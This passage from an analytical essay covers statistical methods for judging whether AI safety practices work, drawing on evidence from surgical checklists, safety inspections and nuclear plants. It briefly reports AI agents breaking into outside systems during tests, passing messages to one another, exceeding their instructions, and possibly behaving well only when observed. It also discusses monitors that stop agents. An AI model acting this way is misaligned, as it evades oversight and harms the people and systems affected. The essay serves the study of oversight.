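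Selective publication can create a similar illusion across many studies. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adoption and three had significantly more. With 101 hospitals, chance alone should produce two or three of each. If hospitals with good results are more likely to publish them, journals will mostly report results like those of the six.

Finally, people often work more carefully when they know they are being studied, which is known as the Hawthorne effect. At one of the eight hospitals, 94 percent of patients received all six of the measured safety steps both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications still fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. The new team briefings, which the researchers couldn't measure, might explain this, but so might attention from the WHO. The improvement didn't depend on whether a data collector was in the room,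 although staff knew about the study in either case.

### A randomised order of adoption

Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, used a stepped-wedge trial, in which every group eventually adopts the practice, in random order. The groups were five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals. After three months without the checklist, the specialties adopted it one at a time, three to four weeks apart. Specialties that had not yet adopted it served as a comparison over the same weeks for those that had.

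Complications fell from 19.9 percent to 12.4 percent of all operations, and to 11.5 percent of those in which staff completed the whole checklist. The 12.4 percent figure is the better guide to the checklist's effect, because the lottery determined when each specialty started using it but not which teams completed it. The complication rate in the 820 operations where staff skipped some or all of the checklist was therefore about 15 percent, which is also well below 19.9 percent, so either partial use helped or something else was improving too.

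Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 percent among patients whose teams completed the checklist, which was not significant.

A lottery can put five specialties in only 5! = 120 orders, so a permutation test based on the order couldn't give a p-value below 1/120. Haugen and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for complications because they counted operations rather than specialties. They did not calculate the correlation between operations in the same specialty, arguing that it has little effect on power in this design. Their p-value therefore probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The mix of operations also changed, because orthopaedic surgery adopted the checklist early and its share rose from 33 to 55 percent. After adjustment for specialty, date and the patients' health, the odds of a complication were still about twice as high without the checklist.

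Of the three studies, this one gives the best evidence that the checklist caused an improvement, but it covers only two hospitals, both of which agreed to take part. The Ontario study is better evidence of what happens when a government pushes every hospital to adopt the checklist. A regulator who wants to require outside testing of AI models faces the same problem, because reluctant firms comply only formally with a practice that willing firms carry out carefully.

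### Workplace inspections chosen by lottery

Safety inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others, which makes inspections look harmful. Inspections that come just after a bad year look helpful instead, because injuries would probably have fallen anyway.

California's workplace safety regulator avoids both problems by choosing some workplaces to inspect at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar, eligible ones that weren't chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on sales, credit ratings, employment or wages.

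The lottery makes this convincing because the regulator ran it, so neither the employers nor the researchers could influence who was chosen. Matching alone can't account for factors that appear in no database, such as a careless manager or an ageing machine.

The same researchers later studied a federal programme that also chose workplaces by lottery. The study covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, reports a 3 percent fall in injuries that kept someone off work (p = 0.07).

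The true effect of an inspection is probably somewhat larger than 3 percent. Inspectors visited only about 80 percent of the workplaces chosen by the lottery, and within three years they also visited 24 percent of those not chosen in a given year. Being chosen therefore raised the chance of an inspection by about 56 percentage points. Dividing 3 by 0.56, as in a fuzzy discontinuity design, gives roughly 5 percent. This correction is rough because the inspections in the two groups happened at different times.

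Five percent is still well below nine, but the two results are compatible because the federal programme targeted the most dangerous workplaces and the study counted only the more serious injuries. The first estimate, of nine percent, may also have been too high by chance, as statistically significant results from smaller studies often are.

Arnold Ventures estimates that each federal inspection prevented 0.8 injuries, a 4 percent reduction, which implies a baseline of about 20 serious injuries per workplace over four years. Across 13,251 workplaces, that comes to more than 250,000 injuries. Even with a lottery and that many injuries, the result fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

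No regulator assigns AI audits by lottery, and Illinois's audits will cover every large developer.

### Nuclear plants that changed owners

Starting in the late 1990s, many US states deregulated their electricity markets, and local utilities transferred about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money, while others expected better management. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014), which first appeared in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (Hausman, 2013), tested these predictions on 103 reactors.

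The risk of a meltdown can't be observed directly, so Hausman used five substitute measures. Three are counts of unplanned power changes, fires, and serious enforcement actions by the federal nuclear regulator. The other two are workers' total and average radiation doses.

| Outcome | Estimated change after a sale | Change for a given level of output |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned power changes | −17% | −28% |
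| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Enforcement actions | −35% | −42% |

The second column adjusts for the sold reactors running more of the time, which gave them more opportunities to go wrong. None of the changes in the first column is precisely estimated, although the data rule out an increase of more than about 6 percent in power changes or enforcement actions. In the last column, the falls in power changes and enforcement actions are significant at the 5 percent level. Workers' total radiation dose fell by an estimated 25 percent.

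Hausman used difference-in-differences to compare the reactors that were sold with the others, about half of the total, that never were. Because the sales happened at different times, one unusually good or bad year across the industry couldn't easily explain the result. The comparison depends on the timing of the sales being unrelated to safety. That is plausible, since states deregulated mainly for political and economic reasons, and Hausman knew of no case where a poor safety record had played a part. Between 1996 and 1998, before any of the sales, the reactors that were later sold had safety records similar to those of the rest.

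Some of her comparisons used already-sold reactors as controls. Sold reactors kept improving relative to the others, so these comparisons understate the benefit. The bias should be much smaller than in the earlier example of two firms, because there were so many unsold reactors to compare against.

A sale also changes much more than a single safety practice. The sales brought new managers and new incentives, since a plant that sells at market prices loses a lot of money whenever it shuts down. They often brought a larger owner too, and *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) notes that most companies had owned only one or two reactors before. Utilities may have repaired their plants to attract buyers, and buyers could choose which plants they wanted. The study therefore shows that safety didn't suffer from all these changes combined, but not which of them helped.

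### How AI developers compare

| Evidence | Units | Frequency of the outcome | What decided who had the practice, or when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklists in Ontario | 101 hospitals | 7 deaths per 1,000 operations | each hospital, under a reporting rule |
| Checklists in Norway | 5 specialties | 20 complications per 100 operations | a lottery |
| Federal inspections | 13,251 workplaces | about 5 serious injuries per workplace per year | a lottery |
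| Nuclear sales | 103 reactors | nearly 1 unplanned power change per reactor per year | mostly state electricity laws |
| Frontier developers | 9 to 12 firms | few known serious incidents, no catastrophe | each firm, often after an incident or a rival's move |

Most of the effects that researchers found in these industries were smaller than a halving. If incidents are independent and two groups of firms have equal exposure, detecting a halving takes about 70 incidents, and detecting a smaller effect takes many more.

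| Reduction | Where researchers estimated one of this size | Incidents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | complications in the first eight hospitals | 160 |
| 17% | unplanned power changes at sold reactors | 900 |
| 9% | injuries at inspected workplaces in California | 3,500 |
| 3% | serious injuries in the federal lottery | 34,000 |

If the AI industry had five serious incidents a year, it would take 700 years to detect the effect of a practice that worked as well as California's inspections. Safety practices at AI companies could have larger effects, because the industry is young and may still be making mistakes that are easy to correct. The hospital that rarely gave antibiotics on time is an encouraging precedent. But being unable to detect a small effect is not a reason to assume a large one.

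The comparison with other industries makes natural experiments on AI developers look easier than they are. Surgery changes slowly, so a study that lasts less than a year can assume that patients at the end are similar to those at the beginning. AI companies change much faster, as Anthropic's rapid handover of research to Claude shows. Surgical checklists are also fairly uniform, whereas "outside testing" may mean very different things at two developers. Of the 92 Ontario hospitals that sent in their checklists, 79 used a version from the same institute.

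The other industries are also much better at detecting incidents. A death is hard to overlook, and a nuclear plant can't hide an unplanned shutdown because the grid meters its output. The law also requires operators to report such events, and federal inspectors can be stationed at the plant. By contrast, none of the four AI developers whose models broke into outside systems during Irregular's tests noticed at the time.

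Hospitals and factories affect each other less than AI developers do. When a hospital in Ottawa adopts a checklist, operations in Toronto don't become riskier. Nuclear operators are more like AI developers in this respect. After the Three Mile Island accident, they realised that an accident at one plant could close them all, so they founded an organisation to inspect plants and share good practice. But they don't compete to release new reactors every few months, as AI developers do with models.

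The Hawthorne effect is also worse in AI, because both the staff and the AI agents can react to being observed. In surgery, the surgeons may take more care under observation, but their patients' bodies don't respond to being part of a study.

AI developers can run the same task with and without a safeguard, an advantage hospitals lack because a surgeon can't repeat the same operation on the same patient to test a checklist.

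The other industries also have better models of how small failures lead to disasters. Unplanned power changes account for a large part of the known risk of core damage from causes inside a nuclear plant, so a drop in them is some evidence that the risk of meltdown has fallen. AI has no comparable model connecting break-ins during tests, or agents that exceed their instructions, to the catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent, so a practice could halve the common incidents without changing the risk of a catastrophe.

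## Planned variation, pooled evidence and the decision to act

A frontier developer can create a comparison without waiting for a law or an accident, by drawing lots to decide which of its agents, teams or models get a safeguard first. Three of the designs below use a lottery, and the last only fixes the question in advance.

| Design | What the lottery decides | What researchers measure | Who must agree | What the result can show |
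|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard trial | which agent sessions or teams get the safeguard | unauthorised actions | the company | the average effect at that company |
| Random-order rollout | when each team or company gets it | the same, in every period | one company or several | the average effect, with nobody left out for good |
| Audit lottery | when auditors come, or how much they can see | problems found, incidents | companies and auditors, or a legislature | what audits find and whether they change conduct |
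| Registered prediction | nothing | an outcome named in advance | nobody, if the data are public | whether a forecast came true, but not why |

### Drawing lots inside a company

Suppose a company wants to know whether a monitor that can stop an agent reduces unauthorised actions, which agents now complete in 2 percent of sessions. If a computer randomly assigns the monitor to individual sessions, the company needs about 4,600 sessions to detect a drop to 1 percent with 80 percent power. If the computer assigns it to whole teams instead, the company needs more sessions because outcomes within a team are correlated. With 500 sessions per team and a within-team correlation of 0.01, it needs about 27,700 sessions, or 56 teams.

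Assigning the monitor to individual sessions works only if one session doesn't affect another. In the Hugging Face case, agents left each other messages, and in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, they reused files from earlier runs. If agents can communicate like this, the company has to assign the monitor to whole groups of agents that can't reach agents in other groups.

The monitor is also the main way to find out what agents do, so sessions without it would seem to have no unauthorised actions. The company can instead run the monitor in every session but let it intervene in only half. In the other half, its alarms go to a log that reviewers read afterwards. Staff would still step in before an agent caused serious harm, and reviewers would count that session as having an unauthorised action.

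A narrow outcome like this also keeps the sample manageable. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that widening an evaluation from one model to a system of several agents adds many sources of variance. With more variance, a study needs more sessions to reach the same statistical power.

Managers may refuse to withhold a promising safeguard from half their teams. In a random-order rollout, as in the Norwegian checklist trial, every team eventually gets the safeguard. Eight teams can adopt it in 8! = 40,320 orders, compared with 120 in that trial. If a new model reaches all the teams in the same month, researchers can still compare teams with and without the safeguard in that month.

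Updates to the safeguard itself are a bigger problem. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of experiments on how access to AI changes what people can do. They found that a model update or a new safety filter can change the treatment partway through a study. The remedies they list include fixed model versions and phased rollouts. A company testing a monitor would similarly have to keep the monitor's version fixed or randomize again after each update.

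Several companies could also adopt a practice in random order. The six that signed the White House accord in September 2026 promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. If they had drawn lots to decide the order in which they started, there would have been 720 possible orders. With four companies there would be 24, which allows a one-sided p-value as low as 0.042, but only if the results fit the actual order better than any other. Each company would also have to accept a start date that might suit its rivals. A government that phases in a rule could draw the order itself.

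### Random audits and registered predictions

California could inspect some workplaces and leave similar ones alone because it had hundreds to choose from. With a dozen developers, it makes more sense to audit all of them and randomise the timing. Suppose each of eight developers gets a surprise audit in four of the next eight quarters. Each developer then has 70 possible schedules, and its audited quarters can be compared with its unaudited ones, so lasting differences between companies don't bias the comparison.

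The estimate will be too small if companies stay careful after the auditors leave, because the quarters without an audit then benefit from earlier audits. Researchers would also have to separate the incidents that auditors discovered from the rest when counting them. Companies are unlikely to volunteer for surprise audits, but a state that requires annual audits, as Illinois will, could choose the month at random.

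Registering a prediction requires much less cooperation. Before Illinois's audits begin in January 2028, a researcher could publish the outcome to be measured, the companies, the statistical test and the results that would count against the audits. A single test of one outcome can use a significance threshold of 0.05, instead of the 0.00077 required after a search through 65 practices.

People who disagree can register their forecasts too. Suppose supporters of audits give a 70 percent chance that reported incidents will rise in the first year, because auditors will find more of them, and sceptics give 40 percent. A rise would then multiply the odds in favour of the supporters' view by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. This is modest evidence, but neither side could claim afterwards to have expected the result all along. Registering forecasts does not separate the effect of audits from the effects of other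 events around the same date.

Companies also need to register their own trials, because otherwise they could publish only the flattering ones. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with experts, and the researchers behind three of them didn't expect to publish, for proprietary or security reasons.

### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Some safety measures are part of training, so a company can't switch them on and off between sessions. The ideal experiment would train many frontier models, some with the measure and some without, but nobody can afford that. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) defines the target of this ideal experiment as the average effect of a change to one particular training recipe, meaning the architecture, data, settings and everything else the developer controls. Researchers can run a cheaper version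 on small models, perhaps training ten with extra examples that discourage deception and ten without, but they have to make assumptions, which the paper sorts into four kinds of validity.

| Validity | Question | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Is the estimate reliable, given the sample? | Twenty models may be enough; two would not be |
| Internal | Did the change cause the difference? | Yes, if nothing else differs systematically between the groups |
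| External | Does the effect hold for the recipe of interest? | A frontier model may respond differently |
| Construct | Do the treatment and outcome match the question? | A quiz on honesty may not measure deception at work |

The main weakness of experiments on small models is that their results may not hold for larger ones. If the extra examples cut deception by nine percentage points in models with 1 billion parameters, by seven at 10 billion and by five at 100 billion, the trend suggests a cut of three points at 1 trillion. Such projections can be accurate. König and colleagues cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power.

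The successes mostly concern training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which changes smoothly with model size. Behaviour that appears only above a certain size can't be studied in smaller models. For example, if only large models recognise that they are being tested, experiments on small models can't show whether training made a large model honest or only careful during tests. Nor can they show at what size the trend stops holding, so researchers have to check at a larger scale.

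Substituting a cheaper treatment threatens construct validity. To study whether models leak private data, researchers often fine-tune a trained model on the data several times, although the main training run typically uses each document only once. Repetition makes a model memorise more, so these studies overestimate how much private data models leak. A developer that relied on them might give up performance for protection it didn't need.

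A developer can also randomly choose which test documents to include in the training data for a single full-size run. This avoids the problem of scale, but every document changes the same model, so one document can affect the outcome for another. The method suits questions about data. A whistleblower policy or an outside audit cannot be tested on a small model, so the evidence has to come from the companies themselves.

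### What embedded evaluators could record

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic said on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team that access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI named its four assessors a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and their access is narrower.

| Company | Evaluator | Status | Scope |
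|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | six people inside by October 15 | roughly what the company's own risk assessors can see |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | under way by October 15 | the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report |
| OpenAI | Transluce | due to start in early December, for six weeks | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | four months, no start date announced | four claims about models subverting their developer |
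| OpenAI | METR | announced November 16 | the largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | announced November 16 | the internal workings of models in training |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access at OpenAI isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the losses of control in 2026 began with such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full results.

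These arrangements could supply much of the evidence that earlier comparisons lacked, if the evaluators keep the right records. To calculate incident rates, investigators need the number of runs searched, including those in which nothing happened. For before-and-after comparisons, they need the date of every change to a safeguard and the models it covered. To judge whether a framework caused a decision, they need the pass mark, the date the company set it and the date the test results arrived. To judge whether an evaluator made a difference, they need to know what the company already knew and what it did next. The records should begin during training, for the reason Apollo Research gives in the Hugging Face case.

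The records also need common definitions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for giving each assessor different terms, time and access. METR is best placed to compare OpenAI and Anthropic because it has agreements with both, but it has wide access at Anthropic and plans to start with a single training run at OpenAI. If it found ten problems at Anthropic and four at OpenAI, the difference in access could explain the gap. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If every evaluator did the same, readers could tell whether restricted access might explain why an evaluator found no problems.

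Conclusions should also state the conditions under which they expire. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks of a change to the system, and they want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. This could help researchers avoid treating an audit of one model as evidence about its replacement.

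Written claims make the record easier to use. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify safety claims the developer has stated. One of the four claims in its pilot is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Such a claim works as a registered prediction if the company can't reword it after seeing the results.

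Anthropic's tiered access for evaluators could also support a lottery. According to Reuters, evaluators in the lowest of three tiers conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish, while those in the highest have employee-like access. Anthropic could have two teams examine the same model, randomly choose which team gets deeper access, and repeat this for several models. Comparing the teams' findings would show how much the deeper access helped.

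Two teams that work separately can even estimate how much both have missed. If one finds 12 problems, the other finds ten and six are the same, the second team has found half of the first team's problems. If it has also found half of all the problems, there are

12 × 10 / 6 = 20,

of which the teams together found 16. Ecologists use this method to count fish. It underestimates the total if some problems are easy for everyone to find, which is likely here.

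Evaluators can also have conflicts of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay another of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. Detailed records are also a target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in 2026, though it believes nobody accessed sensitive information. The company could keep the most sensitive records, while the evaluator holds only the dates, counts and categories.

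### Pooling what several studies show

Suppose a comparison of companies suggests that outside testing prevents two incidents per firm a year, with a standard error of 1. The result is just significant on a conventional test, with a p-value of 0.046. But before the study, a researcher might have expected an effect near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5, because safety practices in other industries have mostly had small effects.

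Bayes' rule combines the two as a weighted average. Each weight is one divided by the variance, so the more precise number counts for more:

updated estimate = (0 × 1/0.5² + 2 × 1/1²) / (1/0.5² + 1/1²) = (0 × 4 + 2 × 1) / 5 = 0.4.

The prior gets four-fifths of the weight and the data one-fifth. The new standard deviation is √(1/5), or about 0.45, and the chance that testing helps at all is 81 percent. Other priors would lead to very different results from the same study.

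| Prior effect | Prior standard deviation | Updated estimate | Chance that testing helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 58% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 81% |
| 0 | 2 | 1.6 | 96% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 99.6% |

With thousands of firms, the standard error would be tiny and all four rows would be nearly the same. With a dozen, the choice of prior can matter more than the data, so a researcher should publish a table like this one instead of a single row. The method doesn't remove confounding. If the adopters would have had two fewer incidents anyway, the estimate would still wrongly attribute part of that difference to adoption.

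The prior can come from other companies in the same study, hence the term "pooling". Suppose three developers run the same trial of a monitor and get estimates of 3, 1 and −1 incidents prevented, each with a standard error of 1. If true effects vary around an average of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same formula moves the estimates to 1.4, 1.0 and 0.6, because most of the apparent disagreement was probably chance.

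The standard textbook example of pooling comes from Donald Rubin's *Estimation in Parallel Randomized Experiments* (1981), which analysed coaching for an American college entrance exam at eight schools. The separate estimates range from a loss of three points to a gain of 28, and pooling narrows them to gains of roughly five to ten. The weak point is that eight schools provide little information about how much the true effects vary from one school to the next. Frontier developers may vary more than schools do, and a researcher who pools their results too strongly could hide the one company where a practice fails.

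Engineering knowledge justifies a strong prior when someone can check the mechanism directly. We can know that cutting the internet connection stops break-ins over the internet without comparing twelve firms. But the prior applies only to that route. If three of a firm's ten incidents went through an open connection and staff isolate the network correctly 90 percent of the time, isolation would prevent an average of 2.7 of the ten. The 90 percent depends on what staff do, as Irregular's unconfigured controls showed. The effect of a safety framework or an audit depends almost entirely on people, so engineering knowledge gives little reason for confidence in it.

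### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Sensitivity analysis estimates how large a hidden difference between adopters and non-adopters would have to be to explain a result. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used it in 1959 to defend the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Smokers developed the disease about nine times as often as non-smokers. For a hidden trait to explain this, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody could identify such a trait.

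Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, turned this into a single number, the E-value. For a risk ratio R above 1, it is

E = R + √(R × (R − 1)).

If firms without live monitoring have incidents at twice the rate of the others, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. A hidden trait could explain the whole gap if it were 3.4 times as common among those firms and also multiplied the risk by 3.4. If one of these factors is larger, the other can be smaller, so a trait ten times as common would need to multiply the risk by only 2.25. Developers differ so much in how many agents they run that a confounder of this size is easy to imagine. A tenfold difference in incidents, with an E-value of 19.5, would be much harder to explain by confounding.

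For averages the calculation is simpler, and the White House scorecard provides a real case. Companies that signed in July 2023 led those that signed in September by 26 percentage points. Suppose the real cause was being a leading developer, and that this described six of the seven July companies and none of the September ones. It would have to be worth

26 / (6/7) = 30 points.

Among those 15 companies, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 32 points higher than the other nine. A confounder as strong as Forum membership would therefore overturn the result, even though the p-value is 0.002.

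The analysis shows how strong a confounder would need to be to explain away the result, but not whether one exists, so it is most useful with a benchmark like Forum membership. It also assumes that chance alone can't explain the result, so researchers should calculate the E-value for both the estimate and the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. With eight firms the interval usually includes no effect. The interval's E-value is then 1, which means that no confounder is needed to explain the result.

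### Acting on weak evidence

Legislators have to decide on audits and testing before most of these studies could produce results. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2025) call in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* for rules that draw on scientific understanding and also speed up the production of evidence. Their proposals include incentives for testing before release, more disclosure of safety practices, monitoring of harms after release and legal protection for outside researchers.

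Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply to calls of this kind in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They value evidence too, but argue that setting too high a standard for it leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose, and new or hard-to-measure harms leave less evidence than familiar ones. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for more evidence to delay regulation.

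The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and his co-authors set out 15 regulatory goals, most of them meant to uncover evidence, including incident reporting, independent risk assessment and protection for whistleblowers. Bommasani and Casper are both listed as authors on *Frontier AI Auditing*, which calls for outside auditors with deep access to non-public information, although Brundage and colleagues note that being listed doesn't imply endorsing every claim. Regulators don't need proof that incident reporting reduces harm before they require it of companies, since one purpose of the requirement is to make such proof possible.

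They disagree about costly rules that can't wait for good evidence, such as a limit on training or a compulsory pause. Recent events support both positions. Ontario pushed every hospital to adopt surgical checklists, and deaths didn't fall measurably. A legislature that copies this approach may burden companies with a practice that does little. But a regulator who insisted on public evidence in August 2026 would not have learned of any of Google's three break-ins.

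Statistical significance is a poor rule for deciding when to act, because it doesn't account for how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose an audit costs $10 million per firm a year and a serious incident does $50 million of damage. With the updated estimate of 0.4 incidents prevented, the audit prevents an expected $20 million of damage and is worth requiring, even though there is a 19 percent chance that it doesn't help. With the most sceptical prior in the table, it prevents only $1 million of damage, which is less than it costs. Two legislators who accept the same study and the same costs can therefore vote differently because they started with different priors.

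The disagreement is sharper over catastrophes. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and audits lowered its annual probability at a firm by one in 10,000, the audits would be worth $100 million per firm each year. No study of a dozen developers could detect a reduction that small or rule it out. Anyone who requires a demonstrated effect will therefore never act against such risks. This is the most serious form of the concern that Casper and his co-authors raise. But the one in 10,000 is a guess, and a similar guess could justify almost any rule, including one that made matters worse. The case for acting on these risks has to come from engineering and from judgement about how a disaster could unfold.

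The size and reversibility of the possible losses matter more in that situation than another p-value. A legislature can require audits for three years, draw lots for the order in which companies start and let the rule expire unless it votes to renew it. If the audits prove useless, the loss is limited. A ban on training above a certain size is harder to justify, because a lost year of development is a large loss and nobody can observe what the banned models would have done. Irreversibility doesn't always favour waiting, though, since releasing the weights of a dangerous model can't be undone either.

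The law can also change whether a company benefits from missing data. A company gains by keeping its records private if a rule applies only after someone has proved harm. It has a reason to open them if the rule applies unless the company can show, from complete records checked by an outsider, that the practice adds no harm.
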